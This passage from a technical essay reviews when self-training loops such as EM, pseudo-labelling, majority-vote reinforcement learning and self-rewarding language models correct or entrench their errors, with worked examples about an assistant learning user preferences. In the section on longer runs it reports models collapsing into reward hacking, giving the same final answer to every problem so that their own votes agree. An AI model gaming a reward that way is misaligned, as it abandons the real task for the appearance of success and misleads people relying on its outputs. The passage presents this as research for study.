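KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the candidate is the current estimate. So B never exceeds the log-likelihood, and it equals the log-likelihood at the current estimate. The M-step chooses the centres that make B as large as possible, which gives

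log-likelihood(new) ≥ B(new) ≥ B(current) = log-likelihood(current)

The guarantee applies only to how well the centres fit the data, so they can still be the wrong centres. A builder who plots the likelihood will see it rise or stay level in every round, even when EM is converging on the wrong groups.

### With two groups, almost any start works

The best-understood case has two groups of equal size and known spread. *Ten Steps of EM Suffice for Mixtures of Two Gaussians* (Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2016) proves that with unlimited data, EM finds the true centres from any start that isn't exactly equidistant from them. From an equidistant start, it puts both centres at the midpoint and treats everyone as one group, but this fixed point is unstable, so any imbalance moves EM towards a correct answer.

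Convergence can be fast even from a very poor start. Suppose the true centres are 100 and 300 words, the standard deviation is 100, and the learner knows the midpoint but begins with its two centres infinitely far apart. After one round, the learner's centres are at 83 and 317. Each later round removes at least 39% of the remaining error, by a bound that Daskalakis and colleagues prove, and ten rounds are enough to bring the error below 1%.

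Xu, Hsu and Maleki (2016), in *Global Analysis of Expectation Maximization for Mixtures of Two Gaussians*, independently reached the same conclusion and extended it to a learner that must also estimate the midpoint. Wu and Zhou show that, with limited data, a single random start very probably leads to an estimate about as accurate as any method could give, even if the groups overlap heavily. When the groups barely differ, though, halving the error takes roughly sixteen times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary estimate.

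These results support the optimists less than they appear to. Nearly every starting point lies in one of two basins, and both count as successes in the theorems. A start on the other side of the midpoint leads to the same pair of centres with the names exchanged. That is harmless if the assistant only needs to find which lengths are popular, because "group 1" and "group 2" are arbitrary names. But if the groups are "satisfied remarks" and "annoyed remarks", the assistant would separate the two kinds perfectly but mistake every satisfied remark for an annoyed one and vice versa.

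### With three groups, the start can decide the result

Now suppose three equally large groups want about 50, 100 and 400 words, with a standard deviation of 10 words within each group. The learner knows the number of groups, their sizes and their spread, and starts with centres at 75, 390 and 410.

In the first E-step, everyone who wants 50 or 100 words is assigned to the centre at 75, because the other two centres are hundreds of words away. The users around 400 are split between those two. The M-step leaves the first centre at 75, the average of its two groups, and moves the others to 394 and 406. In later rounds, these two move slowly towards 400 and the first stays at 75. EM has merged two kinds of users into one and split the third kind in two. It has learned a preference for 75 words that hardly any user has, so its answers are too long for users who want 50 words and too short for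 those who want 100.

More data won't help, because this calculation already assumes plenty of it. The same algorithm on the same data finds all three centres almost exactly in one round when it starts at 60, 90 and 380.

The correct centres fit far better, giving the average user's data a probability density about six times as high. But to reach them from the wrong answer, EM would have to move a centre from 400 to 100, and the positions in between fit worse. The wrong answer is a *local maximum*, better than everything near it but not the best overall. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, prove that such maxima exist for any number of groups from three upwards, even with unlimited data and well-separated groups of equal size. They also prove that the fit at these maxima can be arbitrarily worse than the best. This refuted a conjecture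 that there are no bad local maxima under these conditions.

A designer with no idea where to begin might use three randomly chosen users as the starting centres. In the example, there is a 22% chance that one comes from the two lower groups and two from the group at 400, and EM then ends in the trap. Jin and colleagues show how much worse this can get with more groups. Their construction puts the true centres into two distant clusters, divides each into two smaller clusters, and so on. Once each distant cluster contains at least one starting centre, no centre ever crosses to the other. EM can therefore succeed only if the random draw puts the right number of centres in each cluster at every level, apart from some rare draws that put all of them on one side. Their formula gives these upper limits on the chance of success:

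| Number of groups | Chance that a random start succeeds, at most |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50% |
| 8 | 8% |
| 16 | 0.1% |

With M groups, EM from a random start fails to find the best answer with probability at least 1 − e^(−cM), for some positive constant c, so the number of random starts needed grows exponentially with M.

Jin and colleagues designed these groups to be difficult, and real users may be easier to sort. Barazandeh and Razaviyayn (2018), in *On the Behavior of the Expectation-Maximization Algorithm for Mixture Models*, tried groups with randomly drawn centres, using 30,000 data points and 1,000 random starts. Plain EM often failed, especially with many groups. They then added a penalty that pulls the average of the centres towards the average of the data, since the two must match in a correct answer. With one number per data point, this version found the true centres from 86% of starts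 with three groups, 39% with nine and 2% with fifteen. EM can therefore struggle with many groups even when they weren't designed to be difficult, and an assistant with many users probably serves more than two kinds of people.

### Measuring the basin

Balakrishnan, Wainwright and Yu (2014), in *Statistical guarantees for the EM algorithm*, asked how close to the truth a start has to be for every round to bring EM closer. They compare EM with an imaginary learner that interprets the data using the true parameters. Two quantities matter. One, γ, is how much an error in the learner's beliefs distorts the refitting step, per unit of error. The other, λ, is how sharply the fit would fall off around the truth if the learner interpreted the data correctly. If γ is less than λ everywhere within some distance of the truth, then inside that region

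error after a round ≤ (γ/λ) × error before it

The EM result most useful for understanding bootstrapped learners in general is that a loop corrects itself if correctly read evidence would pull it toward the truth more strongly than its mistakes distort its reading. Both strengths depend on the data and the model, so the same misreading can be harmless in one system and permanent in another.

For two well-separated groups, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that the region of safe starting points extends at least a quarter of the way from a true centre to the midpoint. If the centres were 100 and 300 words, with little overlap, any starting guess from 275 to 325 would be guaranteed to work for the upper one. Later theorems on two groups show that anything above 200 works. The guaranteed radius can therefore be much smaller than the real basin, and a designer's starting guess may still work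 if it falls outside that radius.

The guarantee shrinks when the hidden structure is more complicated. Suppose that any feature of an answer that raises one group's ratings lowers another group's. For a standard version of this problem, the guaranteed radius is 1/32 of the true effect. In another case, some of the features that influenced a rating are missing from the data. If the true effect is as large as the noise and the starting guess is off by the same amount, the guarantee, which here covers a version of EM that takes small steps, requires fewer than 2.4% of the values to be missing. An assistant that sees only the chat, and not the rest of the user's day, is probably missing far more than that.

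With limited data, the error stops shrinking at a floor that depends on the sample size, and further rounds don't reduce it.

For more than two groups, Yan, Yin and Sarkar (2017), in *Convergence Analysis of Gradient EM for Multi-component Gaussian Mixture*, found a guaranteed radius that approaches half the smallest gap between true centres as the groups become better separated. They assume that the learner knows the size and spread of each group. In simulations, a start half the smallest gap away from the true centre led to a wrong answer, so the bound can't be much improved. In the example with 50, 100 and 400 words, the smallest gap is 50, so every starting centre, including the one for 400, would have to be within about 25 words of the truth for the guarantee to apply. If the two most similar groups also set the tolerance for all groups when learning values more generally, a start that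 easily distinguishes people who want opposite things could still be too crude to separate those who differ subtly.

### When the opposite answer fits equally well

A designer who happened to find the right answer could tell it from a bad local maximum, because it would fit the data better. With ratings, however, a wrong answer can fit exactly as well as the right one.

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) studies a classic model by Dawid and Skene in which several raters mark each answer as good or bad. Nobody knows the true labels, and each rater is right with their own fixed probability. EM starts with a guess at the labels, scores each rater against it, then recomputes the labels, giving more weight to raters who scored well. It can learn from a rater who is right only 30% of the time by reversing that rater's marks.

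Suppose three raters with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% mark an answer "good, good, bad". If the answer is good, the probability of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288. If instead the answer is bad and the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 40%, the first two raters are wrong and the third is right, so the probability is again 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288. Every pattern is equally likely under both explanations, so no number of ratings can tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same problem in distinguishing a person's values from their opposites, and here it arises in a model that people use every day to clean data.

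EM's first guess at the labels determines which of the two explanations it settles on. That guess is often the majority vote, which works when most raters are mostly right. But suppose that persuasive wrong answers fool most people, and 101 independent raters are each right only 40% of the time. The majority will be right about 2% of the time, and even less often with more raters. Starting from the majority's votes, EM will estimate that the raters are about 60% accurate and settle with high confidence on the wrong label for nearly every item.

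Gao and Zhou's method for starting EM estimates the share of good answers from an equation with two solutions that add up to 1. One solution leads EM towards the true labels and the other towards their exact opposites. To choose between them, Gao and Zhou assume that the raters' average accuracy is above one half. The method fails if about half of the answers are good, because it then can't estimate each rater's accuracy. Gao and Zhou also prevent EM from setting any rater's accuracy to exactly 0 or 1, because an estimate that reaches either value can never change.

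Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, choose the starting point more carefully. They divide the raters into three groups and measure how the groups' average labels vary together across items. If raters make their mistakes independently, any correlation between groups must come from the true labels, and three groups give enough correlations to estimate how often each group confuses one label with another. The method is called "spectral" because it computes these estimates with a matrix and tensor decomposition. EM starts from these estimates, and a single round is enough to get within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate.

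The decomposition still doesn't determine which of the recovered label types is "good" and which is "bad". To settle this, Zhang and colleagues assume that within each group the correct label is, on average, more likely than any particular wrong one. The assumption is weak, since it allows individual raters to be very inaccurate, but it can't be derived from the ratings.

### Groups of people who want different things

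Dawid and Skene's model assumes that every answer has one true label and treats raters who disagree with it as mistaken, but often people disagree because they want different things. A model trained on the average of their preferences may suit nobody, just as 75 words suited neither of the two lower groups. EM-DPO and MaxMin-RLHF, two methods for training language models on human preferences, therefore use EM to look for groups, alternating between estimating which group each rater belongs to and fitting preferences to each group.

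Swapping the groups' names does no harm here, as long as each person gets the answers that suit their own group. The problem of wrongly merged or split groups does apply, and it may hurt small groups with unusual preferences most. If the starting point gives such a group no centre of its own, EM can absorb it into a larger group and use the spare centre to divide people who hardly differ.

EM also needs enough evidence about each person. Suppose that half the users want brief answers, half want detailed ones, and each picks the version they prefer 80% of the time. If every user chooses between a short and a long answer only once, half will choose each. The same would happen if everyone were indifferent, so no starting point can help EM find the groups. If everyone chooses twice, 68% will make the same choice both times, compared with 50% if they were indifferent, and the groups become detectable.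 A preference data set with millions of comparisons could therefore be useless for finding such groups if each rater contributed only one.

### When more unlabelled data makes a learner worse

All the theorems so far assume that the learner's model is correct. If the model is misspecified, more data can pull the learner away from even a good starting point.

Suppose the assistant's model sorts remarks into "satisfied" and "dissatisfied" using four yes-or-no cues. The first is whether the remark contains thanks, which matches the user's real satisfaction 80% of the time. The other three are whether the remark is short, lower-case and unpunctuated. These are unrelated to satisfaction, but each indicates with 90% accuracy whether she was typing on her phone. The model treats the cues as independent within each category.

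From enough labelled remarks, the assistant learns that thanks matter and the other cues don't, and it is right 80% of the time. Its designers then add many unlabelled remarks and run EM. The strongest pattern in these remarks is that short ones also tend to be lower-case and unpunctuated, and a model with only two categories fits this pattern best if the categories are phone and laptop. Switching to these categories raises the log-likelihood by about 0.51 for each unlabelled remark and lowers it by about 1.73 for each labelled one. Once unlabelled remarks outnumber labelled ones by more than about 3.4 to 1, dividing remarks by device fits the combined data better than dividing them by satisfaction. With enough unlabelled remarks, the assistant's fit to the data improves while its accuracy falls from 80% towards 50%, which is no better than guessing.

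Cozman and Cohen found that unlabelled data can damage misspecified classifiers in this way. Here the damage occurs because the model has too few categories. If it had separate categories for satisfied and dissatisfied remarks from each device, four in all, it could represent the truth, and the unlabelled remarks would do no lasting harm. A designer can't rely on this when modelling people, because no model of them is exactly right.

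Gao and Zhou find a similar weakness in Dawid and Skene's method. When most raters guess at random, the method can pick out the few good ones and recover the true labels where a majority vote fails. But it relies on its model of the raters, and a majority vote is more robust when that model is wrong.

### How far this applies to neural networks

The exact figures don't carry over to value learners. A radius of a quarter or a half only makes sense when the number of bell curves is known and there is a true setting of the parameters to measure distance from. A neural network can represent the same behaviour with many different settings, and nobody knows how to measure the distance between its present state and "what people want". The failure rates for random starts probably don't apply either, because a value learner built on a language model has already been trained on a vast amount of human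 writing.

A designer also can't rely on EM's main guarantee, that the likelihood never falls, because the proof assumes that every round uses the same data. A bootstrapped value learner often shapes its own data, so a better fit in a later round may only mean that the data have become easier to fit.

The traps don't depend on the exact form of the M-step. Jin and colleagues prove that a version of EM that takes many small steps uphill, as neural networks do when they learn, fails from random starts in the same way. This rules out the general argument that enough data and a steadily improving fit will lead a learner to the truth. It doesn't prove that large networks get stuck, since their many more parameters may give them routes around a bad local maximum that three centres on a line don't have.

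The result about flipped labels applies in full because it doesn't depend on the learning algorithm. A pretrained model will usually pick the right explanation anyway, because it has learned from its pretraining text that "thanks" is normally friendly and that raters are normally right more often than wrong. Where these assumptions are wrong about a particular group of people, the model may take that group's ratings as evidence that its members are unreliable.

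## When training on one's own labels corrects errors and when it entrenches them

EM makes repeated passes over a fixed dataset, but most bootstrapped learners built on neural networks use self-training instead. *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (Frei, Zou and colleagues, 2021) traces the practice to Scudder in 1965 and Yarowsky in 1995, and the word "pseudo-label" to Lee in 2013. In 2019 Arazo and colleagues called self-training's typical failure confirmation bias, the name Rabin and Schrag had used for the same fault in people.

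Self-training often works even though nobody tells the learner which of its labels are wrong. Both the theorems and the experiments suggest that the number of wrong labels matters less than whether they have something in common.

### When correct neighbours outvote errors

Suppose the assistant labels remarks as satisfied or dissatisfied, and 10% of its labels are wrong. A network that learned to reproduce these labels perfectly would reproduce the mistakes too. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, study training that also requires the network to give the same label to an example and its *neighbours*, which are variations too small to change the right answer, such as a slightly cropped copy of a photograph or a light rewording of a remark. If the assistant misreads one version of a remark but reads five rewordings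 correctly, the network has to give all six the same label. The correct label fits better because it contradicts only one of the assistant's six labels, instead of five.

For this to work in general, every small group of examples needs plenty of neighbours outside the group, a property that Wei and colleagues call *expansion*. Take any group V within one class (here, the satisfied or the dissatisfied remarks) that is no larger than the misread share of a class. Unless its neighbourhood already covers the whole class, it must satisfy

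share of the class that is in V or next to it ≥ c × share of the class that is in V

The theorem requires c to be above 3, and fewer than a third of the labels in each class to be wrong. The network that best meets both training requirements then has

error after training ≤ 2/(c − 1) × error of the pseudo-labels + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

where μ is the share of examples that a small variation would carry into another class. (If c is larger than 1 divided by the worst error rate in any class, the formula uses that smaller number.) With 10% of the labels wrong in each class, c = 6 and μ = 0.5%, the bound is 5.2%, so training removes about half of the errors. As c falls towards 3, the first factor rises to 1 and the guaranteed improvement disappears.

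So the assistant will recover from a misreading if it understands most slightly different wordings of the same remark. This condition fails for sarcasm. Suppose the assistant takes "great, another essay" as praise. It also takes the nearest rewordings, "wonderful, another essay" and "great, more paragraphs", as praise. The misread group then has no neighbours outside itself, so c is 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee. Training the network to be consistent across rewordings would only reinforce the misreading.

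The limit of one third applies to each class separately, so an assistant can exceed it in one class and still have good overall accuracy. If 10% of remarks express dissatisfaction and the assistant misreads 40% of those, its overall error may be only 4%, but the theorem no longer applies. Wei and colleagues looked for expansion in computer-generated images and found that typical mistakes had correctly classified neighbours. It is an open question whether remarks to an assistant expand in the same way, and the answer depends on which rewordings the designers treat as equivalent.

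Frei and colleagues prove that a learner trained on its own labels can correct its errors if it starts out accurate enough. Their learner draws a straight boundary between two symmetrical clusters of examples. It labels each new batch by the side on which the examples fall, adjusts the boundary slightly, and repeats. If its initial error is below a fixed constant, unlabelled examples alone will bring the boundary as close as desired to the best possible one. People have to supply only enough labels to get the error below that constant, and the number of labels needed doesn't grow with the final accuracy the designers want.

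For clusters shaped like bell curves, though, the theorem's formula puts the constant at no more than 0.16%, or fewer than two mistakes in a thousand. The real threshold is probably much higher, since EM on two such clusters succeeds from almost any starting point. The symmetry assumption is a more serious limitation. It means that satisfied and dissatisfied remarks differ in one direction only, and that everything else about them is noise with no pattern of its own. Real remarks have other patterns, such as the lower-case, unpunctuated style of people typing on phones. Frei and colleagues describe an earlier theorem in which self-training learns to ignore such irrelevant features, but only if the first labeller hardly relied on them, so that theorem doesn't cover an assistant whose early labels depended on punctuation.

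### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Large language models show similar behaviour. In a common form of self-training, the model answers each question several times, and the most frequent final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Reinforcement learning then updates the model's parameters to make rewarded answers more likely.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured how closely the parameter changes from training on a model's own labels match the direction of those from training on the true answers. They used mathematics problems and five models of up to 8 billion parameters. Each training update combines the changes from a batch of questions, which all affect the same parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's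 answer to that question. The other labels in the batch can therefore outweigh a wrong one, unless many wrong labels change the parameters in the same direction.

Random mistakes in the rewards shrink the average update but don't change its direction, as long as fewer than half the rewards are wrong. Suppose each reward has a probability ε of being flipped. A correct answer then earns 1 − ε on average and an incorrect one earns ε, so correct answers keep an advantage of 1 − 2ε. With 30% of the rewards flipped, the average update is 40% of its normal size, and a larger batch averages out the remaining noise.

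Wilson and colleagues compared this with mistakes that follow a rule. They altered about the same share of rewards, but always by marking the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table gives their estimates of how well the resulting direction agrees with the true one. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated, and a negative value means that training moves partly the wrong way. (Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.)

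| Share of rewards altered | Altered at random | Altered by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Larger batches don't help with the right-hand column, because the shared error grows as fast as the true signal.

In these mathematics problems, the mistakes of a majority vote behaved like random ones, and its agreement with the true direction was 0.997. In one model's first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them. A ready-made reward model, a network trained to score answers, had a slightly lower agreement of 0.982. Wilson and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the model giving higher scores to certain kinds of response, such as confident ones, whatever the question.

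The two kinds of training led to different results despite their agreement at each step. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-answer vote on a standard test had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote labels and to 84.5% with true labels. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues compared, the errors also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would have. The researchers expect self-generated labels to fail where one misconception affects many questions, or where training returns to the same questions until the errors build up.

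An assistant's mistakes about people could be random or systematic. If it misjudges one user because of her odd sense of humour, another because of a typing error and a third because he was in a hurry, those mistakes may well cancel out. But if it reads politeness as satisfaction, it will misjudge everyone who complains politely, and adding more polite users to the batch will only reinforce the mistake.

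### What more votes can and can't fix

A designer who distrusts a single reading might have the assistant read each remark many times and take a vote. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways in which such a vote can go wrong. The model has a favourite answer to each question, the one that would win if it answered forever. This favourite may be wrong. The vote may also miss the favourite, because the model answered only a limited number of times. If V is the probability of missing it, then with two possible answers

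- the label is wrong with probability V if the favourite is right;
- the label is wrong with probability 1 − V if the favourite is wrong.

V shrinks exponentially as the number of votes grows. That helps in the first case and hurts in the second, as it did with the 101 raters whom persuasive answers fooled:

| Readings in the vote | Label wrong, if each reading is right 60% of the time | Label wrong, if each reading is right 40% of the time |
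|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 9 | 27% | 73% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

Over a large set of questions, the error rate of the labels approaches the share of questions on which the favourite answer is wrong, and extra votes can't reduce it further. The learner can't find those questions by looking for close votes, because a wrong answer can win by a large margin. Wang and colleagues conclude that a learner generally can't identify this kind of error without outside supervision.

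They give the example of a run with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Almost all the majority answers were wrong from the start. During training, the share of answers that agreed with the majority rose towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. The untrained model got only 0.8% of its attempts right, so accuracy had little room to fall.

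More worryingly, the same experiments showed that training could make the model worse on questions it could often answer. On the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the same small model fell from 39.5% to 10.9% after training on its own majority votes, though it rose from 50.7% to 62.3% on another mathematics test. Wrong majority answers can't fully explain the fall. Wang and colleagues also tried a more careful version of the training, which made smaller updates when the vote was split and reused answers on which the model had once been unanimous. With that version, the model reached 45.3% on MMLU-Pro.

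*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding agreement with the majority drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. The proof treats each question alone, but Wilson and colleagues found that improvement on some questions can correct answers to others. Of 134 hard problems that their model never trained on, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start. After 20 steps of training on majority votes, the majority answer was correct for 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. A wrong majority answer can therefore change, but only if the learner has picked up something relevant from questions it already gets right.

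### Self-reward makes a learner surer of its first guess

A learner can also score its own answers instead of counting votes. Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. Such a model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them, and trains on those scores. The updated model then repeats the process, both writing and scoring the answers.

In the simplified version that Fu and colleagues analyse, the score is the logarithm of the answer's probability. They prove that the initial model's influence decays exponentially with the number of rounds. This seems to contradict the previous section's claims about starting points, so we need to work out what the training does.

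In each round, the learner looks for new probabilities π that earn a high average score without moving too far from the current probabilities π(t). It maximises

average of log π(t) under π − (1/β) × KL divergence of π from π(t)

where β now sets the size of the step and has nothing to do with the reliability parameter. Multiplying by β and writing out the KL divergence turns this into

sum over all answers of π × [(1 + β) log π(t) − log π]

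Apart from a constant, this is minus the KL divergence of π from a distribution proportional to π(t)^(1+β). It is largest when the two are the same, so

π(t+1) ∝ π(t)^(1+β)

(The loss function that Fu and colleagues use for training has β the other way round, which makes the exponent 1 + 1/β. The two agree at β = 1, and both exponents are always above 1.)

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 makes large ones larger and small ones smaller but never changes their order, so the answer that starts out most probable stays most probable after any number of rounds. Suppose a model gives 60% to a wrong answer and 40% to the right one. With β = 1, the wrong answer's probability rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three.

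The same process helps when the model's most likely answer is right, because it makes the model give that answer more often. If the right answer starts at 30% and five wrong answers start at 14% each, the right answer rises to 48%, 81% and 99% over three rounds.

Fu and colleagues measure the quality of the initial model by κ₀, the average over all questions of 1 divided by the probability of the model's favourite answer. A model that gives its favourite 60% on every question has κ₀ = 1.67, whether its favourites are all right or all wrong. Their theorem concerns the share of questions on which, after T rounds, the model still gives its favourite a probability of 1 − δ or less. Up to constants and logarithms, that share is at most

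1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here n is the number of samples in each round, c is the lowest probability the model ever gives to a favourite answer, and γ measures the favourite's lead over the runner-up. The second term in the brackets contains the starting point and shrinks exponentially with T.

Fu and colleagues call the model's favourite response "optimal", but no term in the formula represents what people want. They acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". The theorem covers an initial lack of confidence, which self-reward removes quickly, but not an initial error. A model that starts by mildly misreading most of its users meets the conditions just as well as one that reads them correctly, and ends up equally confident.

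Under this formula, scoring whole responses by their probability also favours the single most likely response over the most likely meaning. Suppose the model gives the right answer in ten different wordings, each with a probability of 6%, and the wrong answer in one stock phrase with a probability of 40%. The right answer's total probability falls from 60% to 18% after one round with β = 1. An assistant could drift towards a wrong reading of its users merely because it always words that reading the same way.

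Real systems differ from this calculation in ways that could help or harm. Training on one question affects the answers to others, and noise can reverse a close ranking. A model that judges answers by reading them, as in the system of Yuan and colleagues, can prefer an answer it was unlikely to write.

*CREAM* (2024) reports two rounds of self-rewarding with the language model Llama-3. The first round raised four of five test scores, and the second lowered four of the five by about half a point each, leaving most slightly above where they started. A version that added a penalty for inconsistency between rounds improved on all five tests in both rounds. The differences are small, and all five tests have answer keys, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the model came closer to what people want.

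### What happens in longer runs

Two or three rounds are too few to show where the process ends. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on its own majority votes for hundreds of steps and tested it on competition problems it hadn't seen. With two of the three training sets, its peak accuracy was about the same as that of a model trained on the true answers. With the third and hardest set, of about 17,000 problems, it kept pace at first, but its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on the true answers kept improving.

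When the model collapsed, its reward from its own votes jumped. It had begun to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, so its votes agreed without it having to solve the problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a similar case with science questions. By step 846, a small model calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but gave 0 as its final answer. All its attempts ended in 0, so the vote was unanimous and the reward was at its maximum.

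This failure differs from becoming sure of a wrong answer the model already favoured. The model's reasoning still contained the right answer, but the reward no longer depended on it. A value learner would fail in the same way if it classified every remark as "satisfied". Its readings would never conflict, and a reward that measured only agreement among them would not discourage this.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or avoid the collapse. Training on the easiest third of the problems worked, even when they used no true answers and picked the problems by how consistent the model's answers were. Stopping at the peak also worked, and they could locate it with true answers for 1% of the problems. Training on fixed labels from the original model was stable too and gave comparable accuracy. However, Wilson and colleagues found in their measurements that labels from the original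 model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but delivered much less of the improvement that true labels would bring. Fixing the labels prevents changes in the model from feeding back into its training, but it also preserves the original model's errors.

The theory of Wei and colleagues suggests another remedy, checking labels against reworded versions of the same question. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that plain majority voting declined sharply on three models while a method of this kind stayed stable. But when Wang and colleagues tried a version of it on the MMLU-Pro questions where majority voting fell to 10.9%, it fell to 10.8%. Rewording a question helps with mistakes that depend on the wording, but many mistakes don't.

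### Self-training on preference judgments

Almost all of this evidence comes from problems with one right answer. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to value learning. It trains a judge, a language model that reads a request and two responses, writes a critique, and picks the better response. Such judges often supply the reward when developers train other models.

The judge compares each pair of responses eight times per round. Each verdict counts as −1 for the first response or +1 for the second, and the judge averages them. It then adds the average of the labels it gave the same pair in earlier rounds, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label. For example, if five of the eight verdicts favour the second response, the current average is +0.25. If two of three earlier labels favoured the first response, the past average is −0.33. The sum is negative, so the new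 label favours the first response even though most of the current verdicts favour the second. Training rewards judgments that agree with the label, and gives a little more reward for critiques that resemble the judge's other critiques.

The table compares this with three alternatives for two sizes of Qwen3. The scores are percentages of correct choices, first averaged over five tests and then for the one test of real users' preferences between chatbot answers.

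| Training | 4B model, average | 4B model, users' preferences | 8B model, average | 8B model, users' preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 63.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 69.8 | 64.7 | 72.5 | 65.4 |
| Majority vote | 69.5 | 61.8 | 71.7 | 65.0 |
| ConsistRM | 71.0 | 65.1 | 73.5 | 67.7 |

These results are encouraging for self-training. The judge that learned from its own labels did better than the one that learned from human labels, and the accuracy of its labels rose from 80% to 91.5% over 320 steps. The memory of earlier labels mattered most. Without it, the larger model's average fell by 3.2 points. When Liang and colleagues removed the pairs with wrong labels and trained again, the average hardly changed (73.3 instead of 73.5), as one would expect if the mistakes were scattered.

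In the majority-vote row, however, plain voting raised the smaller model's average but lowered its agreement with real users. Someone who watched only the average would have thought the judge was getting better at predicting what people prefer.

Liang and colleagues describe their method as free of human annotation, but they used human labels to choose the training pairs. Before training, they compared the model's verdicts with those labels and removed every pair it had judged correctly all eight times. The model never trained on the human labels, but a learner with no access to people couldn't have made that selection. The memory also has a drawback that these tests wouldn't reveal. It makes a label harder for one round of judgments to overturn, whether the label is right or wrong. This helped overall because 80% of the labels were right at the start. If most of the labels about some group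 of people had been wrong, the memory would have slowed any correction.

### Why values may be harder than mathematics

Agreement is good evidence in mathematics partly because there are so many ways to be wrong. If a model solves a problem only 30% of the time, the correct answer can still win the vote if the wrong answers are all different. Judgments about people often have only two possible answers, such as brief or detailed, or satisfied or annoyed. A learner that interprets a remark correctly 30% of the time then gives the same wrong answer the other 70% of the time, and a vote is nearly certain to choose it.

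In mathematics, a model should also end up certain. If it gives the correct answer 70% of the time, raising that to 100% is an improvement with no downside. But suppose that 70% of the users who write "okay, thanks" want brief answers and 30% want detail. An assistant that gives "brief" a probability of 70% has understood the remark as well as anyone could. Three rounds of self-reward with β = 1 would raise that probability to 99.9%. "Brief" would still be the most likely reading, but the assistant would no longer be uncertain enough to ask, and the 30% who want detail would get brief answers. A test that scored only the assistant's top reading would not detect this change.

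The cancelling of errors that Wilson and colleagues observed also needs a varied batch, in which hundreds of unrelated problems affect the same parameters. A personal assistant has only one user. If it mistakes her thanks for a request for brevity, it will do so every time she thanks it, and all its labels about her will share the mistake. Training repeatedly on her chat history is close to the case in which Wilson and colleagues expect self-training to fail, where the same questions return until the errors accumulate. Pooling her data with other people's would add variety, but this would only help with mistakes that are peculiar to her. If the assistant misreads everyone who writes as she does, its labels for all of them will contain the same error, and pooling won't cancel it.

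## Choosing the starting point

Self-training tends to make a learner more confident in what it already believed, so the designers of the brief-or-detailed assistant need to choose its initial beliefs carefully. They can draw on several sources, and most real systems combine them.

A few *seed labels*, given to the learner before the loop begins, can tell it about this particular user if they come from her. A pretrained model already has concepts such as "helpful" and "annoyed", which cost nothing extra to use. An assumption that people are roughly rational, meaning that they mostly choose what they prefer, rules out the explanation in which everyone wants the opposite of what they pick. Many random restarts require no knowledge of people at all, and they show whether the result depends on the start. (Spectral methods can compute a start for EM, but only when the data have a simple, known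 structure.)

A theoretical argument supports starting from the pretrained model. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, study learners that prefer labels that are easy to predict from one another under their prior. They prove that a lower bound on the learner's accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the true labels. A pretrained model is usually the closest approximation available. They warn that a method with the best lower bound isn't necessarily the best in practice, and they haven't compared it with alternatives. For a personal assistant, the match is also imperfect because the pretrained model approximates people in general, while the true labels come from one user.

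### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, rely almost entirely on the pretrained model. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a set of examples without any human labels and then trains the model on the result. One example might be a request, two responses, and the claim that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B, which the model has to mark true or false. ICM looks for the set of labels with the highest

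score = α × sum over examples of log P(label given the example and all the other labels) − number of contradictions

where α is a weight that usually starts at 50. The first term, *mutual predictability*, is high when the model could guess each label from the others, as it could if they all followed one idea. Giving every example the same label would also make the labels easy to guess. The second term discourages this by penalising contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. When Wen and colleagues removed it from the helpfulness task, the search almost always ended with identical labels. Nothing in the formula specifies which idea the labels should follow. That depends on the wording of the claim and on what the model learned in pretraining.

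There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Pick eight examples and label them at random.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely given all the others.
3. If this contradicts an existing label, try the consistent ways of labelling the pair and keep the one with the highest score.
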